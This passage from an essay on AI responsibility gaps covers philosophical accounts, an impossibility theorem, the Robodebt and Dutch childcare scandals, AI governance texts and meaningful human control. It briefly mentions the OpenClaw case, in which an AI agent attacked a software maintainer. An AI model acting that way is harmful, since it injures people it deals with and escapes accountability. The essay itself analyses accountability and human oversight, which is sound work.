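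This gap is harder to fill than a gap in compensation. A government can pay victims from an insurance fund or make companies pay without proof of carelessness, but punishing someone who does not deserve it is unjust. Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution has no reason to object, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries that people will find a scapegoat. In the welfare office, the obvious scapegoat is the caseworker whose sample did not include the mother's file. He also warns that companies might make robots look more human so that people blame the robots instead of the companies.

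### Was the risk a reasonable one?

Many critics of Matthias and Sparrow look for responsibility in an earlier decision. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but chose to drive knowing that one was possible. The chapter argues that people who use self-driving cars or autonomous weapons are in the same position. They cannot say when an accident will happen or to whom, but they know, or should know, what kinds of accident are possible. It allows that there may still be a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

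Johannes Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion about weapons in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), where he argues that commanders do have control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Da Silva reports that Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which something with minimal agency performs an act, nobody is responsible for it, and a human being who did the same thing would be responsible. A landslide that buries a village leaves no gap, even though nobody is to blame, because a landslide has no agency. The harder welfare case meets the first and third conditions, so the only dispute is whether anyone is responsible.

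The director knew that the agent would keep learning and that it might sometimes stop the wrong person's money. By the chapter's reasoning, she could therefore be blamed. But suppose the agent makes half as many mistakes as the staff it replaced, and the office has a quick appeals process that failed this time for reasons nobody could have expected. Then the risk she took was reasonable. Every driver knows that driving can kill, yet people do not blame a careful driver who hits a child who has run into the road. The driver with epilepsy deserves blame because the risk was unreasonable as well as known.

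Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) build this point into their account in *The risks of autonomous machines*, which denies that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that either the harm was blameless, or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame for it. For them, the real problem is what they call a control gap, in which a machine may be riskier than is morally acceptable. On their view, an inquiry into the welfare case should ask whether the office ought to have let the agent keep learning from live cases, given how little it could see of what the agent was learning.

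Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had made a similar argument about weapons. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took proper care, and people accept this as long as the risk was as low as feasible and no group bore too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they say this restates the problem, because engineers have settled standards of care for bridges and people do not yet agree on what reasonable care would be for AI. The criticism is fair, but it also makes the problem look more tractable than Matthias thought, because institutions can develop standards of care.

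One version of the gap survives all these replies. Da Silva describes it as a mismatch between how much responsibility people have and how much others feel somebody ought to have. Suppose the director was slightly careless, perhaps because she postponed a review by a month. She is then only a little to blame, but a whole family has lost its income, so finding her partly at fault does not remove the mismatch.

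The mismatch may not need removing, however. A driver who glances at a phone for a second usually does no harm but occasionally kills someone, and is equally careless either way. Many people feel that a driver who kills someone deserves far more blame, but they may be responding to the death. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that the disagreement is largely about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment, and that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility rather than from advanced technology.

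### Many hands

Bovens's forums face the problem of many hands when they try to find out who did what. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this problem in 1980, before Matthias's paper. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI is not new, and that it reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups, depending on how one thinks of AI's agency.

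A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with a case in which many people share responsibility. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, investigators found that a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, that nobody had checked them, and that the design had several weaknesses. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that many people were responsible. The difficulty was working out how much each of them was responsible for. In a true responsibility gap, even an investigator who knew everything would find nobody to blame.

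Groups can also produce results that none of their members wanted. Da Silva recounts the philosopher Philip Pettit's case of a committee voting on a pay cut, which can be adapted to the welfare office. Three councillors agree to buy the agent if a majority thinks it is accurate, a majority thinks it is lawful and a majority thinks it is affordable.

| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Affordable? | Would buy it? |
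|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The council buys the agent, and each councillor can truthfully say they opposed the purchase. But the councillors chose this way of voting, and any of them could have asked for a final vote on the purchase itself. If they saw the result and let it stand, they share responsibility for it.

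Much of what people call a responsibility gap in AI is probably a problem of many hands, because many companies contribute to a typical system. A system built and used by one person can test whether all of it is. Suppose a programmer writes a small learning program alone, trains it on her own data and uses it to control the heating in the flats she lets. If the program learns something she could not have foreseen and a tenant's pipes freeze, she is the only person to consider, and she may still be blameless. Llorca Albareda could call this an ordinary accident, but then the absence of fault explains the case, not the number of people involved.

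### Taking responsibility afterwards

People can sometimes close a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create such gaps, and asks whether people can close them at will. He compares taking responsibility with giving consent, since in both cases a person can change what others are entitled to expect by saying the right words in the right circumstances. On this view, the director could make herself answerable to the mother by telling her so, even after the harm has happened.

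That would give the mother someone who owes her an explanation and perhaps an apology. It could not make the director blameworthy, because blame depends on what she did before, not what she says now. So Kiener's proposal helps someone answer for the harm but leaves the culpability gap open. Daniel Tigard relies on a similar distinction. According to Da Silva, he suggests that giving reasons can deal with some cases that look like gaps when people think only about blame.

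The proposal also depends on someone being willing to take responsibility. A developer worried about its reputation may say nothing, and politicians have long been able to announce that they take full responsibility without anything changing. An office could address both problems if the director's job description required her to take responsibility and specified what she must do for the victim. But then the duty would come from her post, and her willingness would matter only when she accepted the job.

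Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) argues that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with the systems they help to make, and so ought to take responsibility for the harm even when they are not at fault. This fits how decent people behave. An engineer who shrugged at the mother's story because the tests had been satisfactory would seem to be missing something. It is less clear how far the entanglement reaches, since hundreds of people may have worked on the model inside the agent, and few of them will have heard of the welfare office.

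### Can a gap be welcome?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic than Matthias. He thinks that people who worry about gaps need to say more about when they occur and why they would matter. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that it makes no sense to ask why a gap would matter, because a gap is a place where something ought to be. Anyone who admits that there is a gap in responsibility has therefore admitted that something is wrong. That may be true of the word "gap", but Königs could drop the word and ask why we should be concerned when no one is to blame for a harm.

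One view is that blame prevents harm and shows respect for victims. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that neither purpose always needs a culprit. A programmer can correct a faulty system without anyone being punished, and a funeral honours a dead soldier whether or not anyone is tried. The argument about prevention is incomplete, because somebody has to want the system corrected, and a company that never faces blame has less reason to look for the fault.

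Danaher went further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs or fails someone, and the person who chooses has to live with that. People cope by pretending the choice was easy, handing it to somebody else or taking responsibility themselves, and each approach has drawbacks. He suggested that people could hand some of these choices to machines, so that no other person has to suffer in their place.

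Suppose a welfare office has one emergency flat and two families who need it equally. An official who chooses between them may lie awake over it for years, with little benefit to anyone. If a machine chose, both the families and the official might find the result easier to bear, though a coin would do as well if the claims really are equal. But someone would still have to decide what counts as equal need, and the family that lost could reasonably ask about that decision.

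Stopping the mother's payments was not a tragic choice, because a person who looked at the payslips properly could have discovered that they belonged to someone else. Danaher's argument therefore gives the office no reason to welcome a responsibility gap in her case. Most harmful errors by AI systems seem more like her case than the case of the flat.

### An impossibility theorem

The debate so far consists of examples and intuitions. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical result instead. They consider a group of people and AI agents who act together, and they ask whether there is an acceptable way to divide responsibility for each type of outcome among the members. Write ρᵢ for the share that member *i* receives. They require any division to satisfy four axioms:

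1. **Attributability.** Only members whose actions affect the outcome can have a share. If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0, where CEᵢ measures how much *i*'s action changes the probability of the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share can be larger than their ability to foresee the outcome. So ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, where κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what *i* does and knows.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one member has a share that is not trivial. For some *i*, ρᵢ ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed minimum above zero.
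4. **Completeness.** The shares account for all the responsibility. So Σρᵢ = 1.

The theorem applies to groups that contain a loop, in which people and AI agents each respond to what the others do. The welfare office would have a loop if the caseworker reversed some of the agent's decisions and the agent adjusted to her reversals. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each agent's independence by multiplying the proportion of its actions that its supervisor would not approve by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, both numbers between 0 and 1. Let *a* be the lowest result for any AI agent in the loop, and let *n* be the number of members, human and artificial.

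The proof takes a type of outcome that only the members of the loop can affect. Attributability means that nobody else can have a share. A separate argument is meant to show that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, because each must predict at least one partly autonomous agent. The foreseeability bound then limits each share to at most 1 − *a*, so the *n* shares total at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1, that is, if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

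Suppose the loop consists of the caseworker and one agent, so *n* is 2 and the limit is 1/2. If 80% of the agent's actions fall outside what she would approve and its beliefs score 0.75 for independence, *a* is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Each member can then have a share of at most 0.4, so the shares total at most 0.8 and at least a fifth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. If the office restricts the agent so that only 60% of its actions fall outside her approval, *a* drops to 0.45, each member can have up to 0.55, and the shares can add up to 1.

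According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, audits and oversight boards cannot close the gap unless they also make the agent less independent. The theorem does not apply to groups without a loop, however independent their agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga found no exceptions to their formula in 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

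A weakness of the argument about foresight is that lacking information about an event is different from thinking it unlikely. People who have no idea what an agent will do in a particular case may still know how often it acts in a given way. If the caseworker knows that the welfare agent wrongly stops 30% of payments, she can put the risk at 30%, however independent the agent is. Yet the proof implies that she could not put it above 10% if *a* were 0.9.

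A more basic difficulty is that the axioms can conflict even when no AI is involved. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The stranger dies. Only the man's action affected the outcome, so under completeness he bears all the responsibility. The chance of death was one in six, so under the foreseeability bound he bears at most a sixth. No division satisfies both axioms, although the case contains no loop and hardly anyone would doubt that he is fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that acceptable divisions exist below the limit, but their proof avoids this result by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, whereas in the revolver case the total is one sixth.

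The problem is treating the probability of a harm as an upper limit on responsibility for it. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable enough that the defendant should have taken care, and a one-in-six chance of killing someone easily meets that test. Once the test is met, the low probability does not reduce the defendant's share of responsibility.

Institutions also depart from completeness. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine in support of completeness, but it fits the equation badly because what the wrongdoers owe the victim adds up to more than the loss. Conversely, societies accept that nobody is to blame for some accidents. If the axiom required only a fraction γ of the responsibility to have an owner, the limit would rise to 1 − γ/*n*. Tibebu and Shemtaga also note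 that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, as in some African and Confucian traditions that treat responsibility as collective. A council that holds the welfare office responsible as an organisation takes a similar approach.

Even when the shares do add up, the division may not be acceptable. The model lets AI agents have shares. In the example with *a* at 0.45, the caseworker can bear at most 0.55, so the agent must bear the other 0.45. Anyone who thinks software cannot be responsible will see a gap there too. The manager and the developer have no share, because the proof considers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. In a real office, though, the manager's target and the developer's training affect nearly everything the agent and the caseworker do.

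The foreseeability bound would also give a strange result in the original welfare case. It depends on what people actually know, so the most responsibility the manager could bear would be lower because the manager had not read the developer's warning. An office that adopted the axiom as written would therefore reward managers for leaving warnings unread. Negligence law avoids this by basing liability on what a reasonable person in the manager's position would have foreseen.

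## Why public decisions need someone who answers for them

Even if an inquiry finds that nobody at the welfare office deserves blame, the mother whose payments stopped still has a complaint, because officials used public power over her and she could not get an answer from them. The political argument for human responsibility holds that people who exercise power over others owe them reasons and a way to contest decisions, and that the public must be able to punish or remove those who use power badly. These duties do not depend on blame or conscience, because the power that officials use belongs to the public. An office that had never made a mistake would still have to tell a claimant why it had refused her.

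### Rule by nobody

Hannah Arendt described what happens when these duties lapse. In *On Violence* (1970) she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", a system of offices in which citizens cannot hold any one person responsible. Political thinkers had traditionally defined tyranny as government that does not have to account for itself. By that definition, she argued, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical government of all, since "there is no one left who could even be asked to answer". Its subjects have nobody to argue with, bring grievances to or put pressure on, which she thought made violence more attractive to them.

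Taken literally, Arendt's description is too strong. A welfare office has a director, and a court or a council committee can summon her. Max Weber, the German sociologist, had also seen a benefit in bureaucracy, because officials who apply written rules to everybody have to treat a councillor's cousin like any other claimant. Arendt's description fits best when each official can truthfully send the complainant to someone else. Software makes that easier, because the caseworker can point to the system, the director to the developer, and the developer to the office that decided how to use the product.

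### What people in power have to show

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar applies this concern to algorithms. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they cannot do the same in return. Such power threatens individual freedom, equality between citizens and a community's ability to govern itself. He argues that a good purpose does not remove the threat, and that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator. So Lazar also asks how the powerful use their power and who gave them the right to it. They should follow known and limited rules, treat like cases alike, let people see and dispute the evidence against them, and face removal if they fail. Their authority should come from the public through democratic procedures.

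Lazar argues that people do not have legitimate power if the public cannot tell whether they meet these conditions. He imagines a town that uses a computer to select 100 special litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter that she did not drop. She cannot find out whether he is really a constable, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over her. An AI agent that stops a payment is in much the same position if there is no record of who gave it the power to do so.

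Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, whereas most writers on explanation think they owe them to the person affected. Officials need not write a full explanation of every decision, but they must be able to explain any decision on request and show how the system as a whole works, so that a reasonably competent citizen can judge whether they are using their power properly. Nobody has to understand the billions of numbers inside a model for this, but the office must say which rule it applied, what evidence it used, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people caused the system to decide as it did.

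A patient would probably choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain, so perhaps a claimant should prefer accuracy too. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in controlled trials and usually want what their patients want. Public agencies often have neither advantage. When a judge detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest, for example, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Lazar's reply is weaker for the welfare office, which can find out whose payslips it has and count its mistakes. A claimant might sensibly prefer an agent that makes half as many mistakes. But she cannot tell from a low error rate whether her own case is one of the errors, so she would still need a way to contest the decision.

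Lazar's conditions leave open which reasons are good enough. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, mentions online lenders that judge applicants partly by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. A lender might defend this on the grounds that it predicts who repays, and a rejected applicant might answer that typing has nothing to do with honesty. Accountability becomes a formality if the lender's standards always decide the matter, but anyone could veto a good system if the applicant's always did.

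Binns extends Rawls's idea of public reason from laws to software, so that only reasons everyone could reasonably accept count. This limits both the organisations that use software and the people affected by its decisions. A letting agency could not defend software that had learned from landlords to reject tenants of a certain religion, but a tenant who used to benefit from that prejudice could not complain when the agency removed it. If an organisation can say only that a neural network produced the result, people may decide that its justification fails by default.

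The test is useful even though legislators have usually banned religious discrimination already. Binns points out that they cannot foresee every system, and that an organisation may discover it is breaking the law only when it has to explain itself. The test is weaker where most people share a harsh view. Many voters and politicians think it reasonable to treat benefit claimants as likely cheats, and that assumption contributed to two of the worst failures of automated government so far.

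### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). Claimants had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. The department averaged each person's yearly total and compared the result with what they had reported, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

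A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim nothing, then go back to university, earn nothing, claim a benefit and report her income correctly throughout. The tax office would have a total of A$26,000 for her. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while on the benefit. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the official inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that it assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. The method works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

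The department then asked people to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, it used the average. The department never proved the debts, so in effect claimants had to show that they did not owe the money.

The department raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, the 2022 report in which an Australian Senate committee called for a royal commission, a formal public inquiry. The department pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, without a breakdown. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence to the inquiry.

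Critics attacked the scheme loudly from late 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had struck down averaging in many individual cases long before then. Each ruling helped one person, but the tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at this level, and the department could accept a defeat and keep sending the same letters to everyone else.

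This supports Lazar's view that officials owe explanations to the public as well as to the person affected. The tribunal worked for claimants who appealed, but nobody with power over the scheme had to respond to the pattern in its rulings. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions and that the departments bring them to senior officials' attention.

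The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was "neither fair nor legal". It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body initially declined to investigate, and only in March 2026 did it report that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department in 2015 while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. Both had retired by the time it reported, according to The Point (2026).

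The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The royal commission had referred him for allowing Cabinet to be misled. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as a rejection of the royal commission's findings about him. Two official bodies examined his conduct eight years or more after the event and came to different conclusions.

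The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial. Rules like this protect people from having to incriminate themselves, but a forum with strong powers to get an explanation may therefore make punishment harder. An inquiry into an AI system would also have to decide early on whether its main aim was to learn what happened or to punish someone.

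The government reached a settlement with victims in 2020 worth A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, and taxpayers met the cost. Officials who had left the public service were largely beyond its disciplinary rules, so the royal commission asked parliament to change the law to allow formal findings against former staff and agency heads.

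### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an allowance for childcare in advance, and parents covered the rest of the cost themselves. The administration read the law as all or nothing. If a family received €12,000 and had to contribute €1,000, but had proof of only €900 in payments, the administration would demand the whole €12,000 back. It often treated such families as fraudsters. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

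Officials selected families for checks in two main ways. From 2013, a risk-scoring model trained on earlier cases rated applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Its indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch national. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official reviewing a file received no explanation of why the score was high. Separately, a fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a childminding agency the team suspected. This required no algorithm and did some of the worst damage. Nobody has established what share of the harm came from the model.

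In early 2021, people usually estimated that the scandal had affected about 26,000 parents. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government then promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. Almost 70,000 parents applied for redress, and officials accepted more than half.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, criticised officials and ministers. It also criticised parliament for passing a law that left so little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading of it for years. The case is difficult for anyone who relies on public reason alone, because the people whose job was to test the policy against shared standards mostly thought it acceptable at the time. Parents needed the help of journalists, a few stubborn members of parliament and a lawyer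 willing to keep suing.

One official did object in March 2017. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote a memo saying the administration had acted wrongly in an early group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in late 2020. In late 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for redress.

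Politicians faced heavier consequences than in Australia, at least briefly. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019, and the entire cabinet followed in January 2021. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, then won the March election and led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, so one part of the state paid another. When a whole cabinet resigns as a sanction, the public learns little about what each minister did, and voters are entitled to undo the sanction, which they can do within weeks.

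### What carries over to present AI

Neither system resembled today's language models or autonomous agents. Robodebt used simple arithmetic. The Dutch model learned from data, but it only rated files for people to check. A sceptic could fairly call both scandals cruel policies that happened to involve computers, and Australian officials had used averages by hand before Robodebt. But automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and it removed most of the staff who might have noticed that a debt made no sense.

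The ways people avoid answering for decisions carry over to AI. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updated them for machine learning.

The first, the problem of many hands, has grown as developers build on general-purpose models whose makers may say little about their proper uses.

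The second barrier to accountability is the habit of blaming bugs. Programmers used to speak of bugs as natural hazards for which nobody was at fault. Developers who use machine learning have a better excuse, because some error is unavoidable in any statistical method. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, the developer can truthfully say that this was one of the expected mistakes, but somebody decided that 94% was good enough, and the patient can ask who and why. Officials could not use this excuse for Robodebt, because its software worked as they intended.

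The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. Nissenbaum observed that once people have found one explanation for an error, they tend to look less hard at what human beings did. Cooper and colleagues dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it moves the duty to be accountable from people to software. The industry had recognised the problem by 1979, when an IBM slide stated that a computer can never be held accountable (Blog of the APA, 2023). Nguyen and colleagues report that in the OpenClaw case, in which an AI agent attacked a software maintainer, the maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

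The fourth is ownership without liability. Software companies claim property rights in their products, while their licences disclaim liability for any harm the products do. OpenClaw's licence includes a similar disclaimer covering everyone who contributes to the software.

These barriers can strengthen one another. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 27 AI professionals and reviewed earlier research. They found that long supply chains make AI systems harder to trace, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep the systems that way. They also describe "nominal responsibility", where someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. An example would be a director who must defend an AI agent that only its developer can alter.

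In one respect, holding people to account is likely to be harder for present AI than it was for Robodebt. Robodebt made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, so a single court ruling and a single class action could deal with nearly all of it. A language model that reads claim forms may confuse a claimant with someone else in one case, misread a landlord's letter in the next and mistake a birthday for a start date in a third. Each appeal would seem to concern an isolated mistake. A forum would need statistics on outcomes, including those of cases nobody appealed, to see that something was wrong with the system.

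### Are algorithms easier to question than officials?

Some scholars think automation could make decisions more accountable. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that people often conceal their reasons or do not know them. An auditor can easily run software again on the same claim with only the claimant's nationality changed, but cannot test a caseworker this way. The auditor can also examine the data and the goal that the software's designers gave it.

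The Dutch case partly supports them. Investigators could show that nationality was an input to the model. If officials had simply felt more suspicious of foreign names, that would have been much harder to prove. Language models are harder to check, because they can give different answers to the same file and their stated reasons may not be the real ones. Still, an auditor can test a model on a thousand altered files overnight.

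Lazar thinks this argument underrates people. A human official can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she had and who authorised her, without anyone having to read her mind. An office that uses software can show the same things if it keeps records.

Robodebt shows a bigger difficulty, because inspection exposed the flaw in its averaging rule but no one with power over the scheme had to act on it. Lawyers, journalists and claimants had worked out what was wrong by early 2017, and the department went on applying the rule for almost three more years. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs a forum and the possibility of consequences as well as inspection. Kleinberg and colleagues accept part of this, since they argue that algorithms become easier to question only if the law makes organisations keep records and open them to scrutiny.

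The royal commission recommended that the government make its business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, explain in plain language on its websites how automated decisions work, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit such decisions. Without that body, the department could ignore even a damning report from the experts.

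### How governments word the principle

Governments have agreed on several statements about who should answer for AI. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It asks states to make sure people can always attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", and says that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability.

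The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principles, "AI actors" (organisations and individuals that build, deploy or operate a system) are accountable according to their roles and the context. They should keep records of data and decisions so that others can trace what happened.

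A Chinese government committee of experts issued *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. The norms describe humans as ultimately responsible and tell everyone involved not to evade review. Much of the text is about self-discipline. "Humans" can mean humanity in general, which would not help a claimant looking for a particular official, but the norms also call for clear responsibilities for each party.

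The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. States that ratify the treaty must ensure accountability for harm that AI systems do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

| Text | Who answers | Does it bind? | What remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Natural persons or legal entities | No | Asks states to investigate harm and provide redress |
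| OECD AI Principles | "AI actors", according to role | No | Information that lets people challenge a system's output |
| Chinese ethical norms | Humans, with duties for each party | No | No procedure for individual claims |
| Council of Europe convention | Each state decides | Yes, for states that ratify it | Accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, and a right to complain to an authority |

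The three texts that say most about who should answer are not binding, while the treaty leaves states to decide who answers. Diplomats can agree more readily on firm wording when it has no legal force. The difference may also arise because treaties place duties on states and let each state's own law pass them on to agencies and companies.

Even where the treaty applies, it requires remedies only to the extent that a state's existing international obligations already do, exempts activities that protect national security, and gives states some choice about how to deal with private companies. China's binding rules are in its ordinary legislation. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, for example, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them and refuse one made solely by automated means.

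None of these texts alone would have stopped Robodebt. Australia already had a tribunal, an ombudsman and a federal court, and the Netherlands had equivalent bodies. A mother who wants her payments back will rely mainly on national law, and on whether officials must look for other families in the same position if she wins her appeal.

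## Human oversight: what the rules require and whether it works

Governments that want a person to answer for automated decisions usually require someone to review them. They reason that a caseworker who can reject the software's recommendation makes the decision herself and is therefore responsible for it. But responsibility requires control and knowledge, and a caseworker who approves whatever the screen shows has little of either.

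### Control that is more than presence

Philosophers call the stronger requirement meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) worked out what it could mean for automated systems in general. They observe that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has no information on which to base a decision. Someone with real power over the outcome may still misunderstand what the machine can do.

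They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, and a system must meet both. Under the tracking condition, the whole arrangement of people and software has to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the background because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

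The welfare system has the same fault. The office has a reason to stop a payment when a claimant earns too much to qualify, but the system responds to payslips with the claimant's name on them. These usually show the claimant's own earnings. When they belong to a stranger with the same name, the system still recommends stopping the payment, and the caseworker, who never opens the payslips, still stops it. The developer could retrain the system, or the office could change its inputs, for example by accepting only payslips that carry a tax number. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under control on roads closed to cyclists.

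The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for it. The developer knew about the surname problem but may have thought that the office was responsible for using the product properly. The caseworker knew that people would blame her for a wrong approval but had never heard of the problem. If nobody else were involved, the condition would not be met.

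The manager probably satisfies the tracing condition on a generous reading, because the unopened notice would have explained the fault and managers know that they answer for their offices. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards, and a manager who ignores warnings does not prevent harm. They also think that operators have a duty to check whether a system lets them do their job, and that designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. Designers seem to breach their duty when a screen takes several minutes to produce the payslips.

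A system can be under meaningful human control without being good. Robodebt's averaging rule, for example, may well have met the tracking condition, because it did what the officials behind it wanted.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right therefore depends on whether a human being is really deciding. An organisation can still make a solely automated decision if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human being to intervene.

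The word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, because an organisation can put a person between the software and the result. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes a German case involving one form of this, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrets, would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

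In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have no special duty to explain it, while the bank had that duty but generally lacked the information. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which organisations must obey whether or not anyone complains.

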